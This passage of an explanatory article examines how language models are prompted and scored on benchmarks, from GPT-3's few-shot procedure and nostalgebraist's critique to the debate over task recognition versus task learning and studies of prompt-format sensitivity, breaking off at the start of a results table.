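# Is a benchmark result evidence of few-shot ability? Prompt formats, abstract-reasoning scores and measures of general language understanding

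## How a language model is made to take a benchmark test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers and a procedure for turning a system's responses into a score. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have also used benchmark results to argue that a model has few-shot ability, meaning that it can learn a task from a handful of examples, much as a person can look at two solved puzzles and do the third. This argument became prominent when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's model GPT-3, and critics disputed the claim within days.

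A language model only predicts text, so before it can take a test, somebody has to rewrite the questions as text for it to continue and decide what in its output counts as an answer. The score therefore depends on those decisions as well as on the model.

### Predicting text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every token that might come next. To produce new text, a program chooses a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. To calculate the probability the model assigns to an existing text, the program multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The products become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and with natural logarithms −2.0 means a probability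 of about 13.5%.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the network gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. GPT-3 was a base model with 175 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from the web. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. After "What is the capital of France?" it may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because quizzes often list similar questions one after another.

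The usual remedy before GPT-3 was fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Fine-tuned models had the best scores. Brown and colleagues objected that every new task then needed its own large dataset, and that a model could pick up accidental regularities in a narrow dataset and so do better on the benchmark than on the underlying task. They left the weights alone and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. In zero-shot prompting the prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples. One-shot prompting adds a single solved example, or demonstration, and few-shot prompting adds several. The letter K stands for their number. A few-shot prompt with K = 3 might look like this:

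```
Give the capital of each country.
France: Paris
Spain: Madrid
Lithuania: Vilnius
Brazil:
```

A good continuation is "Brasília". Without the three middle lines, the prompt would be zero-shot. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model gains from the demonstrations lasts only while they stay in the prompt.

One practical reason to include demonstrations is that an instruction may not specify the form of the answer. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200 metres who does not know which columns to include. They also conceded that one-shot prompting, and sometimes zero-shot, seems the fairest comparison with people, but they emphasised their few-shot results most.

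### The GPT-3 procedure, step by step

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew K demonstrations at random from the benchmark's training set, the part that its makers had published for training. They separated the demonstrations with one or two line breaks and put the test question, unanswered, at the end. LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, had no training set, so they drew those demonstrations from the development set, a part meant for trial runs before the real test.

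K, the number of demonstrations, could range from 0 to as many as fitted in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. More demonstrations were usually but not always better, so where a benchmark had separate development and test sets, the team tried a few values of K on the development set and ran the best one on the test set. This is ordinary practice in machine learning, but it complicates the term "few-shot", because a score at K = 32 can depend partly on all the labelled development questions used to choose that value.

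Many benchmarks have yes-or-no answers stored as 1 and 0. These digits are an odd way to continue an English sentence, so the GPT-3 team replaced them with words such as "True" and "False" and treated the task as multiple choice between the words. The team changed some tests much more, including MultiRC, a reading test in which each proposed answer is either right or wrong. Its prompt opened with the heading "READING COMPREHENSION ANSWER KEY", and GPT-3 had to choose between a line with "[True]" before the proposed answer and the same line with "[False]". The heading makes the test resemble a document that normally gives correct answers.

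A LAMBADA passage can continue in many sensible ways, and nothing in it indicates that the benchmark requires exactly one word. For the one-shot and few-shot versions, Brown and colleagues turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank line with an arrow pointing to the missing word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot in the older format. In the new format, it scored 72.5% with one demonstration and 86.4% few-shot. Brown and colleagues explained the gain by saying that the examples let the model infer the one-word requirement. That is plausible, but the ten-point gain over zero-shot is hard to use as evidence of broader few-shot ability, because the format changed along with the number of demonstrations and because learning to give a one-word answer is a modest achievement.

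The last step is to get an answer from the model. For multiple-choice questions, the team compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the options as continuations of the prompt. For open questions, they had GPT-3 generate an answer using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts (here four) at each step instead of only one. They then scored that answer against the reference answer using the benchmark's standard measure, such as exact match or word overlap.

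One pronoun puzzle begins "Grace was happy to trade me her sweater for my jacket" and goes on to say that she thinks it "looks dowdy on her". To answer it, the program replaced the pronoun "it" first with "sweater" and then with "jacket", and compared the probability of the same ending after each. Because the ending is identical, its length and the commonness of its words can't favour either answer. In ordinary multiple-choice questions the options differ in both respects, so these differences can affect which one the program picks.

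### Scoring rules and a worked example

A scoring rule is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities, or the text it writes, into a right or wrong answer. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a program measures the log-probability of each one twice, once after the question and once after a generic prompt containing only the word "Answer:".

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability after the question | Same, per token | Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | Gain from the question |
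|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | −4.0 | −1.0 | −6.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 2 | −3.6 | −1.8 | −8.6 | 5.0 |

The simplest rule picks the answer with the highest total log-probability after the question, which here is A, with −2.0. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* explains that this total reflects how often the model would produce that answer when writing freely after the prompt. The rule tends to favor short answers over long ones, even when the long answer is better, because each further token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one.

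Brown and colleagues used the log-probability per token for most of their multiple-choice tests. The program divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens, which is equivalent to taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer. B now wins, with an average of −1.0. But the later tokens of a long answer are often easy to predict from the earlier ones (after "Kuala", "Lumpur" is almost certain), which raises the average. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours long answers. The average also depends on how a model's software splits words into tokens, so two models could give every possible string the same probability and still get different scores. For this reason, EleutherAI, a research group that maintains widely used testing software, divides by the number of bytes in the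 answer instead.

Another rule divides the probability of the answer after the question by its probability after the bare "Answer:". With logarithms the division becomes a subtraction: log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "Answer:"). The rule is meant to discount answers that are common words and would be likely after almost anything. The question makes C about 148 times more probable than it is after the bare "Answer:", against 7.4 times for B and 1.6 times for A. C therefore wins, even though the model gives it only a fifth of A's probability after the question. Brown and colleagues used this rule on RACE, OpenBookQA and ARC (here a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) because it scored better on the development data for those benchmarks. EleutherAI noted that they gave no other justification.

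If the answer key says C, the model is marked right under the last rule and wrong under the other two, even though its weights, the question and the probabilities are the same. The total measures how likely the model is to write an answer, the average measures roughly how smoothly the answer reads in context, and the ratio measures how much the question raised the answer's probability. A benchmark's makers want to test the model's knowledge, and each rule is an indirect measure of it. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, prescribes different rules for different benchmarks.

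All three rules score the text of each answer separately, in what researchers call the cloze format. The prompt doesn't list the alternatives together, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense. The other common format lists the options in the prompt, as a school exam does. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the prompt asks what the Earth's core is mainly made of, lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz beside the letters A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The program then compares the probabilities of the four letters. Each letter is a single token, so the length of the answers doesn't affect the scoring. The model also needs to run only once per question, while the cloze format needs at least one run per option. The numbers in the table above can't be used to predict which letter would be most probable, because the prompt is different.

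Answering by letter takes a separate skill, which is connecting each letter with the answer beside it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this symbol binding. GPT-3 was poor at it, and in one of the paper's examples it preferred the letter A both when A stood for pizza and when A stood for French beans. A model can therefore get a weak letter score even if it would have done well in the cloze format. A hybrid format lists all the options in the prompt but scores their text. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), small changes to the format or the scoring rule moved models by up to eight places in a ranking.

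Finally, in free generation, the model writes an unrestricted response and a second program looks for the answer in it. That program may search for a pattern, such as a letter after the words "the answer is", or it may be another language model that checks whether the response agrees with the reference. Free generation lets a model reason before it answers, and it is often the only choice for outsiders who test a commercial system. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, ranks the answers of open-weight models by log-probability but has closed models generate text, because their makers do not give access to the probabilities. If the second program does not recognize the form of a correct answer, it can mark the answer wrong. Demonstrations help just by showing the expected form. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5%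 few-shot, while on the similar TriviaQA it rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of the answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. If style accounts for much of the difference, part of the gain on WebQuestions came from presenting answers in the expected form.

### The complaint of May 2020

The dispute over what such scores show began with a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), written just after the GPT-3 paper came out. Nostalgebraist admired the previous model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had also tested on benchmarks, for instance by adding "tl;dr" to the end of an article and treating the continuation as a summary. Nostalgebraist thought that coercing a text predictor onto standard tasks was worthwhile as a half-comic demonstration of how well it handled language in general, like an artist showing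 off by painting with the wrong hand. (This remark is the source of the phrase task coercion, which means rewriting a task so that a text predictor can get a score on it.) With GPT-3, nostalgebraist argued, the scores had become the goal, and the post cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. Nostalgebraist also complained that the paper was about learning from examples but gave that learning little attention. Many figures plotted performance against model size, but only two plotted it against the number of demonstrations, K, and one of those was nearly flat after the first demonstration. A commenter replied that half the graphs compared zero, one and few demonstrations. That was true, but three points can show that demonstrations help without showing whether the model keeps learning as more are added.

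### How testing has changed

Most of the models that people now use have been fine-tuned from base models to follow instructions and hold conversations, and many have been trained further to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, prescribes clear instructions and no demonstrations, on the grounds that this suits chat models. Several of the nine tests in the company's main index are agentic, meaning that the model uses tools to work through a task in many steps. One gives the model up to 500 steps in a sandboxed computer to run code and produce files. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model gets right on its first attempt. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* also uses a single attempt per task, with no voting among several answers. In tests like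 these, the software around the model, called the test setup, now plays much of the role that the wording of the prompt played in 2020.

Demonstrations matter less than they once did, partly because fine-tuned models no longer need them to recognize that they should answer a question. *FewMMBench* (2026), a test of six families of models that handle both images and text, reports that demonstrations brought instruction-tuned models only marginal gains and sometimes small losses, while some base models improved by more than ten points. Going from four demonstrations to eight brought no consistent benefit. These results fit the view that much of the benefit GPT-3 got from demonstrations came from seeing what the test required, though a model that already scores well zero-shot also has less room to improve.

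Developers still test base models much as OpenAI did, because they need to know how training is going before any fine-tuning. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, recommend five demonstrations, because a base model can find it hard to infer the intended task from a short prompt. The Russian company Yandex used five for most of the knowledge tests in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). For hard mathematics and programming it used zero-shot prompts, because it found that the worked solutions in demonstrations can hold the model's own reasoning to a similar length. It scored those problems by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, with k as high as 32. For agentic tests it fine-tuned every base model first. Even a base model's published score may therefore involve no demonstrations.

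In 2020, researchers included demonstrations in the test prompt, and the argument was over how much of the score came from learning from them. In 2026, scores for chat and reasoning models usually come from prompts without demonstrations. Such a score may be excellent evidence that the model can do the task, but without a comparison it can't show whether the model can learn a task from examples. To test that, researchers have to vary the demonstrations deliberately, preferably in a task where the examples provide information that the instructions leave out.

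*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) is one such attempt. Fruit words stand for the points of a graph, and the model has to name the point two steps to the right. The experimenters gave three recent commercial models 0, 2, 8 or 32 demonstrations, told them to reply with one word and no explanation, and turned their reasoning off or, for one model, down to a low setting. All three benefited substantially from demonstrations, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32. A model might have raised its accuracy somewhat by eliminating unlikely words, so the experimenters also shuffled the sequence of words in the test question. The models did clearly worse on the shuffled version, so elimination alone cannot account for the gain.

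## What a few-shot score could mean: learning a task or recognising it

Demonstrations can raise a model's score in two ways. The model can use them to recognise which of the tasks it can already do the prompt calls for (task recognition), or to learn a rule or a way of matching inputs to answers that it did not have before (task learning). The terms come from *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023). A translator who sees two English sentences with their French versions, and then a third English sentence alone, recognises a request for a translation. A person who sees invented symbols paired with numbers and works out the code has learned something new, and few-shot ability requires this second kind of success.

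Brown and colleagues used the term "meta-learning" for the whole process in which a model builds up a broad set of skills in training, then uses them at test time to adapt to a task or recognise it. A footnote specifies that the term is neutral about whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training. Their discussion of limitations describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill entirely anew. They placed translation near the familiar end and thought that unscrambling words and using invented words were probably new to the model. They added that it is not clear what people learn from scratch either.

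### Why a rising score fits both

Suppose that a model attempts the intended task with probability r, and that when it does so it answers correctly with probability a. If it scores nothing otherwise, its expected score with K demonstrations is

S(K) = r(K) × a(K)

Two models could both score 20% with no demonstrations, 60% with one and 80% with eight, but for different reasons. Model R only gets better at recognising the task. It attempts the task a quarter of the time with no demonstrations, three quarters of the time with one and always with eight, and gets 80% of its attempts right throughout. Model L always attempts the task and only gets better at doing it, so its accuracy rises from 20% to 80% as it works out the rule. Their graphs of score against the number of demonstrations would be identical. nostalgebraist wanted more graphs of this kind from the GPT-3 paper, which would have shown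 whether the gains continued but not what caused them.

GPT-3's score for translating Romanian to English, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation, was 19.9 with no demonstrations, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64. Nobody can learn Romanian from one pair of sentences, so the first demonstration must have prompted GPT-3 to use an ability it already had. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist, writing as nost, reports that a blogger called janus found a similar pattern in translation from French. When GPT-3 failed with no demonstrations, it often didn't attempt a translation at all, and produced a blank line or more French instead. In terms of the formula, r was low and a was high.

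### The arithmetic argument

Brown and colleagues also devised their own tests to separate real learning from familiarity with similar text. Ten were arithmetic tests with 2,000 random problems each. A typical question was "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted. The few-shot prompts contained 50 solved problems.

| GPT-3's accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | One | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
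| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17 of them, and many of GPT-3's mistakes looked like calculation errors, such as failing to carry a 1. Nostalgebraist accepted this and asked what the 50 demonstrations were for. GPT-3 might have learned real arithmetic, including the meaning of "plus", from the many sums in its training text, in which case the demonstrations would add little. Or it might have a general ability to work out arbitrary formal systems, including fake arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else. Then the demonstrations would matter a great deal, because they would show which system applied,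 but GPT-3 would be a general reasoner of a kind that nobody expected a text predictor to be. Nostalgebraist wrote that if Brown and colleagues believed that, they would surely have made it their headline.

Nostalgebraist's best guess was that "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" meant recognition, where the model learns to add during training and the demonstrations show it that addition is the current task. But nobody who can add needs 50 examples to recognise addition. The fiftieth would help only if it ruled out something the first 49 had not, such as what Nostalgebraist called "trollish formal systems that look like addition 98% of the time".

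The scores for two-digit addition support this. The first demonstration added 22.7 points and the other 49 added 0.4. Longer sums fit less well. In four-digit addition, the first demonstration added 10 points and the rest added another 11.5, which is a large gain if the model only needed to recognise the task as addition. Brown and colleagues wrote that the gains suggested adaptation to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task".

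### Demonstrations as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the argument more exact. The probability of a task after some demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability, meaning its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of those demonstrations if that is the task:

P(task | demonstrations) ∝ P(task) × P(demonstrations | task)

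One of nostalgebraist's trollish systems is ordinary addition except that "52" in a question really means 37. Each problem contains two numbers between 0 and 99, so a 52 turns up in about 2% of problems, and on the other 98% the strange rule and ordinary addition agree. The chance that 50 random demonstrations all miss the difference is 0.98^50, or about 36%. When that happens, the demonstrations fit both rules equally well and don't change the odds between them. It would take 149 demonstrations to have a 95% chance of exposing the difference. Anyone who is sure after 50 examples, or after two, that the task is ordinary addition is relying on the prior, which favours addition because it is common and the strange rule is absurd.

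Now suppose that 1,000 rules are equally likely beforehand, so the prior doesn't help and only the demonstrations can identify the right one. If each demonstration eliminates 90% of the remaining rules, the list shrinks from 1,000 to 100, then 10, then 1, so about three demonstrations are enough. If the eliminations are random, however, one wrong rule will survive three demonstrations on average, and a fourth is a sensible precaution.

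In neither case does an ideal reasoner improve steadily over dozens of examples, yet GPT-3 kept improving on longer sums. One possible explanation builds on a remark in the 2021 essay. A base model predicts what people write, including their mistakes, so it has to estimate how reliable the current writer is. Somebody who gets nine sums in ten right would produce 50 correct answers in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Fifty correct sums are therefore strong evidence of a careful writer, and a model that has inferred this should give the correct answer a higher probability. Even the fiftieth example would then carry some information, though about the writer rather than about addition. The published scores can't confirm this explanation, and one of them is hard to fit to any simple explanation. The second-largest model in the paper, with 13 billion weights, got 15.4% of two-digit additions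 right with no demonstrations, 73.0% with one and only 55.5% with 50. With 2,000 problems, a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance in which problems were selected.

Bayes' rule needs a list of candidate tasks to start from, but it doesn't specify where the list comes from. A model that had practised all 1,000 rules in training would need about three demonstrations, and so would a model that could construct them on the spot. Learning also requires some prior. There are 10,000 possible two-digit additions, and 50 demonstrations cover at most 0.5% of them. A learner with no expectations about the other 9,950 could infer nothing about them from those 50 answers. Learning therefore differs from recognition in whether the model had to assemble the rule from simpler parts or already had it as a familiar task, and this difference is a matter of degree, as Brown and colleagues' spectrum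 implies.

### A theory of recognition

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turned the recognition account into a mathematical theory. ("In-context learning" usually means whatever a model gains from its prompt. Like "meta-learning", the term covers both learning a task and recognising one.) In the theory, every training document has a hidden concept that determines how one token leads to the next. The concept behind short biographies, for example, leads from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. The same inference applies to the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". No biography reads like this, but the biography concept explains the text better than other concepts, so the model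 continues with "Polish".

Formally, the model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Leaving aside prior probabilities, a wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is exp(n × r), where n is the number of demonstrations and r is the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much worse the wrong concept explains each demonstration. If r settles at −0.5, the wrong concept's relative weight falls to 0.7% after ten demonstrations and to 0.005% after twenty. As n grows without limit, only the right concept keeps any weight, and the model's predictions become as good as they can be.

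The proof needs each demonstration to carry enough information to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, in which a nationality leads abruptly to another person's name. It also assumes that the right concept is one of those that generated the training documents. The theory is therefore about selection from a known stock, and it leaves open what happens when the task is new. Xie and colleagues also proved that longer demonstrations can reduce errors, which means that the inputs carry information about the task as well as the pairing of inputs with answers. (This is one reason why experimenters later tried demonstrations with wrong answers.)

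Xie and colleagues then trained small models on artificial text with this structure. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and larger models did better even when they were no better at predicting the training text. In some settings, models scored higher with no demonstrations than with a few, an oddity also seen in GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper's main results were scores that rise with both K and model size. Because the same pattern appeared here in a setting built around selecting known concepts, it doesn't prove that a model has learned a task. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 also works by selecting known concepts. Its documents were generated with hidden Markov models, which jump at random between hidden states and emit a token from each, and real text is much messier. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since extended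 the Bayesian account to large models in practical settings.

More recent theoretical work, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), examines the case that Xie and colleagues set aside. If a model has trained on a fixed set of tasks, the best strategy for its training objective is to treat every new prompt as one of them. Success on a task outside the set departs from that strategy and so needs explaining. In the simple learning system the paper analyses, the component responsible for this success appears in the second of three phases of training. In the third phase, further terms pull the system's estimate towards the nearest training task. One system can therefore both generalise to new tasks and treat them as familiar ones, and these tendencies can conflict.

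*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by studying training data. It treats choosing the right task and generalising to unseen tasks as separate sources of error. Training data with heavier tails, meaning more unusual cases, improves task selection but harms generalisation when data is limited.

The circuits inside a network don't divide cleanly into learning and recognising either. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies four circuits in transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors. Some rely on induction heads, which find earlier parts of the prompt that resemble the present one and use what came next. Another, which the paper calls a task recognition head, combines evidence from the whole prompt into an internal summary of the task, which later layers apply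 to the new question. Although this resembles pure recognition, the same circuit can generalise to new tasks, but only under much stricter conditions than an induction head needs.

### The replies of 2020

Several commenters on nostalgebraist's post thought that GPT-3 really was a general reasoner. One was almost certain of it because of the jump from zero-shot to few-shot arithmetic. The commenter argued that the weights don't change, so all of the improvement happens while the model reads the prompt, and the model must therefore be able to detect and repeat arbitrary patterns. The improvement does happen while the model reads the prompt, but so does recognising a task, and Xie and colleagues' models also improved with fixed weights.

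Brown and colleagues had better evidence of learning from their word puzzles. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word with a random symbol or space between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It scored 8.3% with no demonstrations, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with 100. They argued that GPT-3 seemed to learn these tasks during the test, because it could hardly do them zero-shot and such artificial puzzles were probably not in its training data. This is reasonable evidence of something beyond the kind of recognition seen in translation. But GPT-3 could already spell, and the demonstrations may mainly have shown that each garbled string hid an English word. Its results on reversed words suggest that demonstrations didn't supply a skill it lacked. The rule is very simple, but GPT-3 scored only 0.4% with 100 demonstrations. It may have inferred the rule and been unable to apply it, since it processes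 text as tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as individual letters.

A commenter called dxu listed eight tests from the paper on which scores stayed flat as models grew and then rose sharply. If abilities can appear suddenly, dxu argued, a weak few-shot result at one size is little evidence of how the next size up will perform. Nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw mostly noise. There is some support for each view in the scores. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence implies another, dxu saw regular improvement once models were large enough, but the few-shot scores of the four largest were 56.3%, 49.5%, 60.6% and 72.9%. On the hardest round of ANLI, a similar test, the largest model scored 40.2% and the next largest 34.5%. Brown and colleagues estimated the standard deviation at 1.2 points, so noise is a poor explanation for that gap.

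Few-shot accuracy on two-digit addition clearly jumped across the three largest models, from 11.9% to 55.5% to 100%. Accuracy with no demonstrations also jumped, from 2.5% to 15.4% to 76.9%, so most of the sudden gain came from an ability to add that the largest model had already learned in training. In a reply to the 2021 essay, Janus later suggested how gradual progress can produce such jumps. If a task takes 100 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never succeeds. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Nostalgebraist thought this might explain the arithmetic results.

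Dxu also objected to nostalgebraist's proposal to test GPT-3 on fake arithmetic. Dxu argued that many people can't work out an unfamiliar operation from a few examples, which is why such problems appear in IQ tests, and nobody concludes that those people lack general reasoning. This is a fair reason not to read too much into a failure, but it doesn't make success at ordinary addition evidence of general reasoning.

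Nostalgebraist later judged that the post had held up well. He or she still criticised the paper for using the term "meta-learning", which had caused a lot of confusion, and for spending most of its effort on matching the results of BERT, an older and far smaller model, when GPT-3 could probably have done new things. Nostalgebraist did not retract the arithmetic argument, but did withdraw a complaint about the name GPT-3 and the remark that this was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. It is worth knowing what happens at such a scale, nostalgebraist now thought, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". The post had also been too confident that large models are fundamentally like small ones. And it had treated few-shot prompting as a laboratory demonstration, so nostalgebraist was surprised when OpenAI decided to offer GPT-3 as a service that people would control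 through prompts.

The blogger gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) is less forgiving. It describes "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" as the consensus of 2020 and presents the next two years of progress as refuting it. That progress is strong evidence against the expectation that larger models would disappoint. It also weakens the half of the arithmetic argument that relied on a general reasoner seeming improbable in May 2020. The other half is unaffected, because a model that knows addition still has little to learn about it from 50 sums.

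### Guessing what the tester means

In the 2021 essay, nost uses the term "guess-what-I-mean" bias for two errors that arise when a tester reads a prompted score as a measure of ability. One is to underrate a model that can do a task but fails because the prompt did not make clear what the tester wanted. Janus gave an example in reply to the essay. Asked in plain English to sort a list of five whole numbers, GPT-3 succeeded 28% of the time. Ten demonstrations raised this to 50%. With a prompt written like Python documentation and no demonstrations, it succeeded 76% of the time. That prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 must already have been better at sorting than the ten-shot score suggested.

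The other error is to overestimate how fast ability grows with scale. Larger models tend to be better both at the task and at guessing which task the tester means, but people usually credit the whole improvement to ability at the task. Suppose a small model attempts the right task half the time and gets 60% of those attempts right, for a score of 30%. A larger model attempts it 95% of the time and gets 66% right, for a score of about 63%. The score more than doubles, although ability at the task grows by only a tenth.

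The same reasoning applies to the finding that larger models gain more from demonstrations, which Brown and colleagues took as a possible sign that larger models are better meta-learners. Janus found that larger models also gain more from a prompt with no demonstrations. Measured against a control prompt that gave no hint of the task, the zero-shot prompt accounted for a larger share of the few-shot score in larger models, leaving a smaller share to the demonstrations. Even so, janus believed that GPT-3 could do some real learning from context. For example, it keeps track of a character's personality in a story it has never seen, and it must get that information from the story.

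Nost proposed testing models by fine-tuning them, which directly rewards a model for using whatever ability it has, as food at the end of a maze rewards a mouse. On most tasks, GPT-3's few-shot scores were about level with those of a fine-tuned BERT model some 500 times smaller, so either GPT-3 had much more ability than its few-shot scores showed or the extra size had achieved very little. Nost thought no amount of prompting could settle which. Fine-tuning is a good way to measure what a model can do, but it is less useful for measuring few-shot ability because it removes the need to pick up the task from a few examples.

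### What each reading predicts

Recognition and learning both predict that demonstrations will help. They differ on what should happen when an experimenter changes the test.

| Change to the test | If the model recognises a known task | If the model learns a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Many more demonstrations | Gains stop once the task is clear | Gains continue as long as the rule is still in doubt |
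| A clear request in place of the demonstrations | Much the same score | A lower score, unless the request spells out the rule |
| Wrong answers in the demonstrations | Little change, if the task is still recognisable | The model follows the wrong answers |
| A rule unlike anything in training | Failure, or answers that follow a familiar rule | Success that depends on how complex the rule is |

nostalgebraist predicted that if GPT-3 did its sums by general reasoning, it should do about as well on fake arithmetic as on real arithmetic, perhaps a little worse, but certainly far better than chance. Its scores should also depend much more on how simple the fake system is than on how closely it resembles real arithmetic. A model that scored well only on systems close to real arithmetic would be relying on what it had already learned.

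The two processes can also occur together, in proportions that vary with the model and the task. Pan and colleagues measured them separately in GPT-3 and two other families of models, using text classification tasks. Recognition alone gave scores well above chance, but it did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations. Learning appeared in larger models and improved steadily with more demonstrations.

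## Experiments that change only the prompt format or the scoring rule

Language models can react strongly to changes that a person taking a test would hardly notice, such as replacing "Answer:" with "ANSWER -". Since 2023, several groups have measured how much scores change when the model and the questions stay fixed and only the prompt format (its wording, layout, separators, answer labels and order) or the scoring rule changes. These experiments show how large a difference between two scores has to be before it needs an explanation, though they don't test whether a model learns from demonstrations. The size matters because some of the evidence for few-shot ability consists of differences of five or ten points.

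### The early experiments

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats. The formats keep the wording of descriptors such as "Passage" and "Answer" but vary the separator after each descriptor (such as a colon, a dash or a line break), the spacing between parts and the capitalization. Multiple-choice formats also vary the style of option label, such as (A), [A] or a Roman numeral. For each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, the team drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, which is the accuracy in the best format minus the accuracy in the worst. They kept the demonstrations and their order fixed because those also affect accuracy.

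The median spread was 7.5 points. Later papers usually quote the maximum, 76 points, which came from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. That is an extreme case, but on a fifth of the tasks the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The spread persisted with larger models, with instruction tuning and with five demonstrations instead of one. For GPT-3.5, the median spread in a search over 320 formats was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

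The choice of format also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B scored at least two points higher than the other in one format, it scored at least two points lower in a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A significance test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not in the choice of format.

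In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models on four classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. With one prompt template, Llama 2 70B beat another open model, Falcon 40B, by 76% to 73%. With another, Falcon won by 79% to 72%. A poor template could reduce even the strongest models to guessing. The best templates for one model often did badly with another, even within the same family, and stopped being the best when the demonstrations changed. Researchers therefore can't find one good format and use it for everything.

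These results also show that a single run can hide the effect of extra demonstrations. Over 30 runs that varied both the template and the demonstrations, Llama 2 70B averaged 83% on film reviews with two demonstrations and 92% with four. The standard deviations, which measure how far single runs typically fall from the average, were 14 and 9 points. Comparing one run of each kind could therefore easily have shown a loss, despite the clear average gain.

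Alzahrani and colleagues tested how format changes affect leaderboards, using 11 models and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. Shuffling the answer options, or replacing the letters A to D with rare symbols, changed the ranking. On three subjects that the team had checked by hand to ensure that no option referred to another's position, shuffling moved Yi-6b from third place to ninth. Yi-34b lost five points but stayed first because it had led by more than that. A leaderboard can therefore be fairly reliable at the top but unreliable in the middle, where models' scores are close together.

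### Models of 2025 and 2026

The effect is much smaller in recent large models. In *When Punctuation Matters* (2025), Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues used 52 tasks and the same kinds of format change as Sclar and colleagues, with two fixed demonstrations in every prompt. They tested eight small open models on all the tasks and two large models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of them. On those ten tasks, over ten formats, the results were:

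| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over formats (points) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
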